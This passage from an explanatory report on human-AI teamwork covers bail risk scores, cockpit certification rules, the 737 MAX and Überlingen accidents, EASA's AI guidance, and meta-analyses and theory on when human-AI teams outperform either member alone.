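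The algorithms and the courts differed too. The mid-Atlantic city developed its algorithm on local defendants, and the scores strongly predicted misconduct. In Dane County, Griffin and colleagues found that people with high and low PSA scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The city's judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the prosecutor almost never attended. In Dane County, the judge may have learned more from the lawyers. Ben-Michael and colleagues also describe one judge, who decided both with and without the PSA and may have resembled the best tenth of the city's judges.

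Judges' reasons for following advice also vary. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because they made leniency less risky for judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

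Every judge in the mid-Atlantic study had the algorithm's advice, so the study compares judges assisted by the algorithm with the algorithm alone and cannot show whether the advice helped. The Dane County experiment did test whether advice helped, and it found no measurable benefit. The county could still lower the PSA's rate of unnecessary bail by changing the formula that turns scores into recommendations. This would correct a badly placed threshold, but it would not help if the score itself barely separates people who will return to court from those who won't.

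## Aircraft cockpits: certifying the crew and the machine together

The manufacturer of an airliner's cockpit equipment has to show that a trained crew can do its job safely with that equipment, so the regulator is approving the assisted human. A county, by contrast, can give a judge a risk score without first showing that the judge will decide well with it. The aviation rules do not, however, require the crew to do better than it would without the equipment, or than the machine would alone.

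### Equipment that allows for mistakes

In Europe, the requirement is CS 25.1302, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certification specifications for large aeroplanes. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* includes the text of the requirement and detailed guidance. CS 25.1302 covers the equipment that pilots use from their seats to operate the aircraft. The manufacturer must show that qualified pilots, trained on the equipment, can safely perform their tasks with each item, both by itself and together with everything else on the flight deck.

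The rule has four parts. Pilots must have the controls and information their tasks require. These must be clear and easy enough to reach when a task is urgent, and they must show pilots the effects of their actions. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. Finally, it must, as far as practicable, enable the crew to manage the errors people can be expected to make with it.

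The American rule, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, has the same four parts in almost the same words. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted it in 2013, six years after the European version. FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) aimed to bring the American guidance into line with Europe's too. Both rules exclude malicious acts, reckless acts and lapses in manual flying skill.

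The fourth part assumes that even rested, experienced crews using well-designed equipment will make errors. Regulators used to accept some designs known to cause errors, on the assumption that training or procedures would compensate. EASA now considers this reasoning often inappropriate, but it does not hold the equipment responsible for every error. For example, a pilot misunderstanding a controller's instruction does not mean that the manufacturer should have replaced the radio with text messages.

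### From a list of tasks to a simulator

The table follows the main steps in the European guidance, using an invented device that suggests where to land after an engine failure.

| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Describe the equipment's function and the crew's tasks | The device ranks nearby airports, and the pilots check the weather and runways before choosing one |
| Assess how new, complex and interconnected it is | Pilots have never had such a ranking, and it combines fuel, weather and navigation data, so it needs close scrutiny |
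| List the requirements and agree with the regulator how to show that the design meets each one | A drawing can show where the controls are, but not whether pilots understand the ranking |
| Identify errors that pilots could reasonably make | The pilots accept the first airport without noticing that its weather report is old |
| Show how the crew can manage each error | The screen shows the age of the report, and the pilots must confirm the new route |
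| Try out realistic scenarios, then test the final design | Crews divert in a simulator when the device has ranked the best airport third |

The first step requires a specific description of the display. EASA does not accept "enhance situation awareness" alone, because many different displays do that. The manufacturer also has to say which assessments, decisions and actions it expects from pilots who use the information.

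Manufacturers can find foreseeable errors by looking at what has gone wrong with similar equipment in service and at general knowledge of human performance. They can then make sure that the crew can notice and reverse an error, or that its effects are obvious and harmless enough for the flight to continue safely. Otherwise, they can discourage the error with a guard over a switch, or use the system's logic to prevent it from having any effect. Too much protection can also be dangerous, because a crew might not be able to shut down a burning engine in time if the shutdown switch had several guards and confirmations.

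Manufacturers can run early evaluations on unfinished equipment, usually without the regulator present. The regulator attends formal tests, which use equipment that matches the final design. The manufacturer and regulator must agree on who will take part and how much training the participants need beforehand. The choice of participants matters because a company's own test pilots may cope with a failure that would confuse an ordinary airline crew.

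The results require more interpretation than those of a reader study. EASA warns that a session without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too easy. Errors may mean that the design, procedures or training should change, but they may also mean that the scenario was unrealistically hard or the participants had too little practice. EASA tells manufacturers to state their objectives and assumptions before a session, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result. It does not set a maximum error rate because it considers one infeasible.

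### The 737 MAX: a simulator test without the alarms

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed soon after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a false sensor reading activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing had assessed this danger. It deals mainly with the rules on system failures rather than 25.1302, but Boeing's assessment under those rules also depended on assumptions about what the crew would do.

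Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up when it was already high relative to the oncoming air. A high reading from either of the two sensors measuring this angle could activate the software, which then moved the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. They had to use a separate pair of cutout switches to stop it permanently.

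Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counteract it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the force on the controls and follow the procedure they had memorised. Both assumptions were consistent with the FAA's requirements and guidance. Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the requirements for the design, procedures and training had to be.

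Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS. In the accidents, that false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The pilots in the simulator dealt only with the stabilizer's movement and its effects. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect a crew's response.

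Three crews faced the real failure, and each responded differently. The day before the Lion Air crash, the aircraft's crew used the cutout switches and flew on to their destination. The crew on the accident flight countered more than 20 MCAS activations but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the cutout switches and later restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB emphasised that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions.

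A wrong assumption about pilots can make an otherwise careful safety calculation wrong. Suppose a malfunction occurs once in a million flight hours, and the calculation assumes that every crew recovers without a crash. If one crew in ten actually fails to recover, the malfunction causes one crash in ten million hours, 100 times the limit of one in a billion hours that aviation rules typically set for a catastrophic failure.

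Even a realistic simulator test could miss a problem of this size. If one crew in ten would fail, all five crews in a test would pass 59% of the time (0.9^5). A small test could have looked reassuring if its crews had performed like the successful one on the earlier Lion Air flight. Testing more crews would help, as would designing scenarios around the combination of alerts most likely to confuse pilots.

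The NTSB made seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to ensure that when manufacturers assume pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly, they consider every alert that could accompany that failure. It also wanted better ways to check assumptions about pilots, and cockpit systems that show which action is most urgent.

Regulators and investigators differ on what such methods can do. EASA's guidance, written in 2007, says that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew errors. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that reached a similar view, but thinks later research has probably produced more rigorous ways to assess how well a design tolerates errors. The two positions are compatible if the aim is to find dangerous combinations of alerts, which is much easier than precisely estimating the probability of a rare human error.

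MCAS also shows how hard it is to separate automatic systems from those that crews use. EASA's guidance on how cockpit systems should behave does not cover systems that run with little or no human interaction, such as engine-control computers. MCAS needed almost no attention from pilots when it worked, but they had to respond promptly when it failed. An approver who tested such a system only in normal operation would conclude that the crew hardly mattered.

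### When the aid misses an event

The 737 MAX crews had to interpret many alerts at once. People can also fail to act because an aid gives no alert, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students did a simplified flight task on a computer, which included watching gauges and responding to certain readings. Some had an automated aid that told them when to respond and what to do. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but could be wrong, whereas the gauges were always right.

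When the aid missed an event, participants using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants who faced the same events without an aid. Besides these errors of omission, participants with the aid made errors of commission, following its wrong instructions about two thirds of the time although the gauges contradicted them.

An aid that is nearly always right could still have made these participants worse overall. If unaided people catch 97% of all events, the aid can improve their performance by at most 3 percentage points on the events it reports, while their performance falls by 38 points on the events it misses. The aid would therefore have to miss fewer than about 7% of events to help at all. An aid can help more where unaided performance is poorer, as it is in mammography.

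The participants were not pilots and had little at stake, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already found similar errors among professional pilots in a simulator. The experiment also shows why a group without the aid matters, which the scenarios that manufacturers run under 25.1302 can leave out. A manufacturer who gave everyone the aid would see that people missed 41% of the unreported events, but might conclude that the task was hard. Only the results from the group without the aid showed that people could do the task almost perfectly.

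### Deciding in advance whom to obey

If a crew receives two conflicting instructions, it may have no time to work out which is better. On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the passenger jet's collision-avoidance system, known as TCAS, commanded a climb, while the cargo aircraft's commanded a descent. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

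The two TCAS units had coordinated their commands, one to climb and one to descend. The controller could not see those commands and did not know he was contradicting one of them. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. Once one crew did the opposite, the other crew's correct response increased the danger. Germany's accident investigators also blamed the international rules for TCAS, which they found incomplete and partly contradictory.

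International procedures now tell crews to follow a TCAS command even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such a command, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions that affect its flight path. Radiologists decide case by case whether to accept or override an AI, but these procedures settle that choice in advance. They cover a narrow situation in which the machine has information that the controller lacks and each crew's safety depends on what the other crew does.

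TCAS needs the pilots to carry out its command. Its calculations assume that they will normally start the manoeuvre within about five seconds. Testing the software alone could show whether its commands would separate the aircraft, but an approver would also need evidence that crews respond fast enough and in the right direction. A rule about which instruction to follow makes the crew's response more predictable, but not certain.

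### EASA's levels of AI

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, whereas a machine-learning system learns much of its behaviour from data. EASA is preparing separate requirements for such systems. Its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) sets out the plan, and the agency has already applied its early guidance to some certification projects through special conditions. EASA sorts AI into levels by how the system and its user share the work. The first two columns of the table follow EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The last column shows what an approver would most need to test.

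| Level | What the AI does | Performance that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information with no direct user interaction or link to a decision | The AI alone |
| 1: assistance | Supports a person's understanding or decisions | The assisted human |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Takes decisions or actions automatically while a person oversees them | The team, especially when the AI fails |
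| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | The AI alone, plus any remote supervisor |

The hypothetical landing device would be at Level 1 if it only ranked the airports, and at Level 2 if it also changed the route while the pilots supervised. At Level 3, it might land the aircraft with nobody on board able to intervene.

EASA also divides Level 2 into *cooperation* and *collaboration*. In cooperation, the system helps the person achieve their own goal and follows a division of tasks fixed in advance. In collaboration, the two work towards a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as the situation changes, so they need a shared awareness of the situation. If the system returns the fuel calculation to the pilot, but the pilot thinks the system is still handling it, the pilot may discover the misunderstanding too late.

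So "team" means something different here than in most medical studies. A radiologist who sees an AI's output still makes the final decision, whereas at Level 2 the system can act first, and the pilot has to notice a bad action and reverse it. An experiment in which people accept or reject written advice would provide little evidence of how well pilots do this.

### Explanations, awareness and hand-over

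EASA has published its guidance in stages. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on AI, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA says it includes guidance on explaining the AI's output and on safe interaction between people and AI. The paper's objectives vary with the risk, so a device that could endanger the aircraft must meet more of them than a minor convenience.

The manufacturer first works out which outputs users need explained. An explanation should be clear and help the user judge whether a decision is appropriate, and its detail should suit the task and the time available. The landing device might show only "runway too short" during an emergency and the full calculation when the pilots have time to plan. But pilots could understand an explanation and still accept bad advice because of it, so a manufacturer would have to test both whether pilots understand the explanation and whether it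 helps them reject bad advice.

For collaborative systems, Issue 2 also covers shared awareness and changes in who does what. A system might need to ask the pilot to check a decision, suggest an alternative to the pilot's plan, or adjust the division of tasks. The user should also get information about unsafe conditions in time to correct them, so that a safe hand-over is possible. This doesn't help a pilot who is too busy to take over, so the existing cockpit guidance already requires manufacturers to show that crews can complete their share of the tasks without excessive workload in normal and abnormal conditions.

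In June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 3, which extends the guidance to Level 3, and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent, and adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions (EASA, 2026). Hand-over is harder with a remote supervisor, who may have to understand an aircraft's situation from a screen after paying little attention to it.

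The concept papers are guidance, but in November 2025 EASA started turning them into requirements with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight. In slides presenting the proposal, EASA moved over-reliance from the ethics assessment to human factors, which is sensible because researchers can observe over-reliance in a simulator. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls the proposal the first comprehensive attempt to regulate AI across all parts of aviation.

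Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as a first step, with a second proposal planned for 2026 that would apply the general framework to each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences, airports and ground equipment among those the work may affect. EASA's conference paper for a September 2026 meeting lists NPA 2025-07 and the proposed Issue 3 among the agency's recent work but does not mention the second proposal, which suggests that EASA had not published it by then.

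### A safety level without a control group

Neither the cockpit rule nor its guidance requires a trial that compares crews with and without the equipment. A manufacturer may avoid repeating tests by showing that a new design is similar to an approved one, but this comparison does not measure whether crews perform better or worse with the new design.

The proposals on AI have not clearly changed this. EASA expects NPA 2025-07 to maintain the current level of safety, which makes existing aviation the benchmark for the regulation as a whole. For individual systems, EASA suggests that authorities ask what evidence supports the system, whether it covers abnormal conditions and whether the expected human role is realistic. EASA also warns that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. But its suggested questions do not include whether the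 crew and the AI together do better than either would alone.

There are reasonable grounds for leaving out such comparisons. Pilots cannot fly a modern airliner without instruments, so "unaided" has no obvious meaning for much of the equipment. Accidents are also too rare for a trial to show a difference in deaths. But researchers could test an optional adviser, such as the invented landing device, by giving some crews the ordinary cockpit and others the same cockpit with the device, then comparing their choices, response times and workload. Scenarios in which the device was wrong would show whether it made crews perform worse than they would without it.

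Comparing the crew with the AI alone would also be informative at Level 2. Suppose the device chooses a safe airport in 98 of 100 simulated emergencies. If the pilots correct one of the two bad choices but replace three good ones with bad ones, the team is right in 96, so the pilots have made the outcome worse on average. A regulator might still keep them in charge because simulated emergencies cannot cover every real one, but it would know that their oversight needed improvement.

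### One pilot in place of two

Proposals to reduce the crew do require an explicit comparison. Airlines carry extra pilots on long flights so that some can rest while two remain at the controls. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, an aircraft would carry only two pilots, and one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Single-pilot operations, a more ambitious proposal, would have one pilot for the whole flight. EASA commissioned a study of both proposals from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published the results in 2025.

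The study examined whether one pilot with the cockpit's systems would be as safe as a conventional crew, with two pilots at the controls and the same systems. Both arrangements use automation, so this was not a comparison of humans with a machine. It resembles the Swedish mammography trial, which compared one radiologist and an AI with two radiologists for most of the women.

The study concluded that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot at the controls during the cruise would be as safe as having two. It identified several gaps in the evidence:

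- If the lone pilot becomes incapacitated, the aircraft needs a reliable way to detect this and remain safe until the other pilot returns.
- A lone pilot may become drowsy with nobody there to notice.
- The resting pilot may be confused or slow for some time after waking.
- No second pilot is present to check settings, notice errors or share the work in an emergency.
- The lone pilot may need to leave the controls, for instance to use the toilet.

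As in a non-inferiority trial, the burden of proof was on the new arrangement, and the evidence was not strong enough to meet it. The study did not show that reduced crews are more dangerous. Its result applies to current cockpits, and a system that detected drowsiness, checked the pilot's actions and kept the aircraft safe during an incapacitation could change the answer.

The second pilot's contribution is especially hard to measure. Suppose one pilot makes ten serious errors in a given period and the other catches eight. A system that replaced the second pilot would have to catch at least eight of the same ten without adding dangerous errors, and also cover the second pilot's other tasks. But EASA's cockpit guidance says no validated method can reliably predict how often crews make errors. Manufacturers who want to remove a pilot would therefore need better evidence about human error than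 the regulator has so far required for cockpit equipment.

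## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Only four of the eight cases have figures for the human, the AI and the two together. For the chatbots, the table uses the first GPT-4 trial, by Goh and colleagues.

| Case | Measured | Missing | Comparator | Ranking found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Human, AI, team | None | Unaided radiologists | AI above most radiologists; team about level with the human |
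| Wrong suggestions on mammograms and slides | Liver slides: all three. Planted mammogram errors: team | Mammograms: human, and a real AI | Liver slides: unaided pathologists | Liver slides: team, then human, then AI, though the team's lead could be chance |
| US mammography software | Human, team | AI alone in routine use | Radiologists without the software | Team no better than the human |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | Human, AI, team | None | Doctors with their usual references | AI ahead; team about level with the human |
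| Swedish breast screening | Two humans, AI-supported pathway | AI alone | Two radiologists | Pathway found more cancers |
| Diabetic eye screening | AI | Human, team | Fixed thresholds | No ranking possible; AI passed |
| Bail | Judge, judge with score; score alone by estimation | None | The judge without the score | Judge about level with and without the score; score alone imposed more unnecessary bail |
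| Cockpits | Crew with the equipment | Crew without it, machine alone | A safety requirement | No ranking possible |

None of the four complete cases clearly achieved complementarity. The AI alone outperformed unaided people on the chest X-rays and in the GPT-4 trial, and people performed about as well with assistance as without it. Unaided people outperformed the AI alone on the liver slides and at the bail hearings, where assistance made no measurable difference on average. In the prostate experiment and the later GPT-4 trials, assistance seemed to help, but individual doctors using the AI did not outperform the AI alone.

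Some of the people had information that the AI lacked. Radiologists could read the patient's history and the judge could listen to the lawyers, but in the GPT-4 trial the doctors and the model worked from the same text. Extra information gives people something to add, but they may still combine it poorly with the AI's output. The chest radiologists improved when they had the history, but not when they had the AI's help.

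The cases also differ in how they divided the work. In all four complete cases, the person and the AI answered the same question, and the person made the final decision. In Sweden, the AI determined how many radiologists should read each mammogram, and in eye screening it determined which patients a specialist should see. These two arrangements have some of the most encouraging results, but each lacks at least one of the three figures needed to tell whether it achieved complementarity.

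Results in practice were sometimes worse than in the laboratory and sometimes better. American mammography software did not deliver the improvement expected from early tests, while the Swedish pathway found more cancers in a working screening programme. Evidence from practice is scarce. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and found that most of them reported benefits for teams, but they usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients.

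### The pattern in 106 experiments

The eight cases were chosen for their interest, so they could easily give a distorted picture. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a broader test. They included only experiments that reported all three figures, and these 106 experiments provided 370 comparisons of accuracy, error or quality.

To put these on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

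| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against unaided human | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, human stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would score 6.4 points above the human alone and 2.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The typical system in these experiments would therefore pass a test of augmentation but fail a test of complementarity.

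Most of the eight cases are decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, people produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The review had only 34 comparisons for creation tasks. The average gain in these could be due to chance, but the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant.

The results differ more by whether the human or the AI was stronger alone. When the AI was stronger, people did much better with its help than without it (*g* = 0.74), but still much worse than the AI alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that outperforming the unaided human is easy in this situation, since a person can improve just by always following the AI. When the human was stronger, the team usually outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good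 at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Their data fit this explanation but do not test it, because the experiments also differed in many other ways.

The liver slides and the bail hearings fit the split only loosely. In both, the human did better than the AI, but adding the AI produced no clear gain over the human alone. An average across experiments also poorly predicts how any one system will perform. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in their results on complementarity reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance in sampling participants.

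### How far to trust the average

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few involved anything like current language models. Participants ranged from doctors to students and people paid to do small online tasks. The review leaves out tasks that a human or an AI cannot do alone, where a team might be most useful.

The benchmark is biased against the team because researchers identify the better of the person and the AI after seeing their scores, and the higher score may be partly luck. If a person and an AI are both truly 80% accurate, chance might put their measured scores at 78% and 82%. A team that is also 80% accurate would then seem to fall 2 points short. This bias matters most when the person and the AI are closely matched, so it is unlikely to explain the large shortfall when the AI was clearly stronger.

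A single accuracy score can also hide the reason for keeping a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail decisions as examples of work in which a rare error can be extremely harmful. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents a few disasters could still be worth keeping involved.

Participants may also have had too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the review and found that only 10 included conditions in which people were told the right answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases. Relative to the better of the human or AI alone, teams seemed to do better with this feedback (*g* = 0.12) than without it (−0.17), but the interval for the difference, −0.01 to 0.69, just includes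 zero.

The difference between studies with and without feedback was larger when the AI's output came with explanations. *g* was −0.31 with explanations but no feedback and 0.30 with both, though the second estimate was still compatible with no gain. No study in the review varied feedback experimentally, so some other feature of these studies could be responsible. Feedback is also hard to provide in some of the eight cases, such as bail.

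### What later reviews found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Human-AI teams again outperformed unaided humans (*g* = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but did worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This shortfall was smaller when outlying experiments were excluded (−0.20).

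The first result comes from 1,955 comparisons and the second from only 171, because few of the newer studies tested the AI alone. Most research on generative AI therefore cannot show whether the person improved on the system's output. The experiments that did test the AI alone may also be unusual.

Dividing the work, for example by giving the person and the AI different subtasks, was associated with better results against both benchmarks. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few to settle the question. The newer finding is also tentative, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. The agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI model checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but the human checks were equally small and the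 researchers did them themselves.

Reviews limited to medicine reached similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that teams rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone in studies that tested both.

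### When a team can outperform both

A team that chooses between a human's answer and an AI's can outperform both only if the two make mistakes on different cases and someone can tell which is right when they disagree.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measures the first condition by the *error correlation*. Each case gets a 1 if the human is wrong and a 0 if not, and a second 1 or 0 for the AI. The correlation between these two lists is 1 if the human and the AI are wrong on exactly the same cases, 0 if knowing whether one is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is, and negative if each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

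For a yes-or-no question, the share of cases that both get wrong follows from this correlation, *ρ*, and the two error rates, *h* for the human and *m* for the AI:

**both wrong = *h* × *m* + *ρ* × √(*h*(1 − *h*) × *m*(1 − *m*))**

The table applies the formula to a human who is right in 80% of cases and an AI that is right in 90%.

| | Error correlation 0 | Error correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 78% |
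| Only the AI right | 18% | 12% |
| Only the human right | 8% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 8% |
| Highest accuracy from choosing between them | 98% | 92% |
| Disagreements to settle correctly to outperform the AI | More than 69% | More than 86% |

If their errors are independent, the person and the AI disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those 26, or 69%. Always following the AI would settle 69% of disagreements correctly, so the person has to do better than that to improve on the AI alone. If the errors overlap more, the possible gain shrinks from 8 points to 2, and the person has to settle a larger share of disagreements correctly. If the person and the AI were both 80% accurate, the person would only have to settle more than half of them correctly.

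This arithmetic helps explain why teams in the meta-analysis fell short when the AI was stronger. The more accurate the AI is, the less often it should be overridden, and the better the person must be at recognising when to do so. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) add a behavioural reason, drawn from seven clinical case studies. When the AI is much stronger, people can become less likely to correct it, which they call a dominance trap. They also found that a team could outperform both the person and the AI despite some automation bias, provided the two made different errors.

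The chest X-ray case met the first condition but not the second, because a statistical formula combined the radiologists' judgements with the AI's predictions better than the radiologists did. This contrast is common. According to Berger and colleagues, complementarity is well documented when a formula combines independent human and AI judgements. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar advantage for groups of several humans and several AIs on written cases, where the humans and the AIs made systematically different errors.

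Different strengths can be enough for a team to outperform both its members, even if nobody can settle individual disagreements. For example, a human might be right in 90% of cases of one kind and 70% of another, while the AI has the opposite record. If the two kinds are equally common, each scores 80%, but giving each kind to its better reader would score 90%. According to Ferrario's summary of a 2022 result by Donahue and colleagues, a team cannot outperform its better member overall if that member is at least as good as the other on every kind of case and the team's error rate on each kind lies between those of its members.

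People often do not know how good an AI is at their particular task. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when such a person could still be sure of gaining from an AI's numerical predictions. Their benchmark is easier, since the team only has to outperform the unaided human. If the predictions are at least somewhat informative and the AI's errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's, a cautious rule for using the predictions guarantees an improvement. If the errors do go in the same direction, the guarantee requires a more informative AI or a less accurate person. On real forecasting and social science questions, human and language-model errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to look for factors that others had missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

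### Confidence and a disputed impossibility result

Guo and colleagues suggest using confidence to settle disagreements. They use *metacognitive sensitivity* to mean how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They calculate it as the gap between the agent's average internal evidence when the true answer is yes and when it is no, divided by the random variation in that evidence. If the averages are 60 and 40 and the variation is 20, the sensitivity is 1. If an AI reports 90% confidence in every answer, its confidence doesn't help its user choose, however accurate the AI is overall.

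Their rule gives more weight to the member with the higher sensitivity, then follows whichever member has the higher confidence. They claim that above some threshold of error correlation, no rule based on the two answers and confidence levels can outperform the better member. They reason that when errors overlap heavily, both members are practically guessing in the cases where they still disagree.

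They tested this on data from people and AI models sorting pictures into 16 categories. In pairs below the threshold, combining the answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points (interval 3.9 to 4.5). Above it, the gain was 0.3 points and could have been due to chance. A formula combined the answers, so the results show how much a team could gain but don't measure how well people would have done by looking at the AI's answers.

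The results support the idea that overlapping errors leave less to gain, but the exact threshold for error correlation is doubtful. Guo and colleagues put it at about 0.8 for two members who are each 80% accurate, and at roughly the members' accuracy in general, so it should rise as members improve. Yet they also say that higher accuracy makes complementarity harder, and that near-perfect members must make almost uncorrelated errors to achieve it. Their formula for the best possible team also gives an impossible 75% accuracy for two members who independently flip coins and whose confidence is uninformative.

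The impossibility claim also seems too strong. When two members are equally accurate, a team gains if the more confident member is right in more than half of their disagreements. A high error correlation makes disagreements rarer, but confidence can still be a useful guide when they occur. It would be reasonable for an approver to measure how much a device's errors overlap with its users' errors, but the approver should not reject a device because the overlap crosses this threshold.

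Guo and colleagues exclude teams that discuss a case and arrive at an answer neither member had. A team can also do better than choosing between its members' answers by averaging numerical estimates. If the right figure is 100 and the human says 90 while the AI says 110, their average is better than either estimate. Ferrario proves that a team making such estimates can outperform whichever member is better in each case.

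### An inventory game in which the team came first

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants decided how much stock to order in a computer game based on real sales data. They earned profit on each sale and paid to store unsold stock. Shipments could arrive late or get lost.

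Each participant played three games in random sequence, one under each arrangement. A conventional ordering formula made recommendations in all three. In the first arrangement, the participant saw only the formula's recommendation. In the second, a language model reviewed the recommendation, and the participant saw the model's advice and reasoning before ordering. In the third, the model placed the orders, and the participant could give it general guidance every four periods.

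| Arrangement | Normalised profit (95% margin of error) |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person with formula | 0.466 (±0.025) |
| Formula and language model, no person | 0.482 (±0.007) |
| Person deciding with advice from the formula and model | 0.534 (±0.020) |
| Model deciding with guidance from the person | 0.464 (±0.018) |

People who made the final decision with the model's advice earned about 11% more than the automated system and 15% more than people with only the formula. Everyone had at least the formula's recommendation, so the comparison doesn't include unaided people. It does show that human judgment and the model's advice each increased earnings.

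The game met both conditions for complementarity. The formula calculated precisely but could not detect a sudden change in demand. The model could detect one, but it sometimes classified random variation as a change or did not detect that an order was lost. Baek and colleagues found that people intervened at such moments. Participants could see that the goods had not arrived, whereas a radiologist often has no comparable sign that an AI is wrong. They also chose a quantity, so they could order an amount that neither the formula nor the model had proposed.

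The automated system performed only slightly better than the people with the formula, so participants did not have to compete with a much stronger AI. Giving participants the final decision also seems to have mattered, because when they could only guide the model, profit was no higher than without them.

Baek and colleagues compared the distributions of scores to show that some players did better with the AI than either they or it would have done alone. An average gain would not be enough to show this, because it could arise if weak players simply followed the AI and strong ones ignored it. Suppose 50% of players with the AI's advice scored above 0.55, but only 15% of similar players without it did. Then at least 35% must have needed the advice to pass that level, and if the AI alone scored below 0.55, those players also outperformed the AI. In the real data, the same reasoning implies that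 at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the game, outperformed both the AI and their own unassisted level.

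## Automate the task or redesign the assistance

When an AI alone outperforms the people using it, a hospital or court could remove those people from the decision or change how they work with the AI. The argument for removing them is that their changes to the AI's output do more harm than good. Many studies report enough figures to check this.

### How many wrong overrides a person can afford

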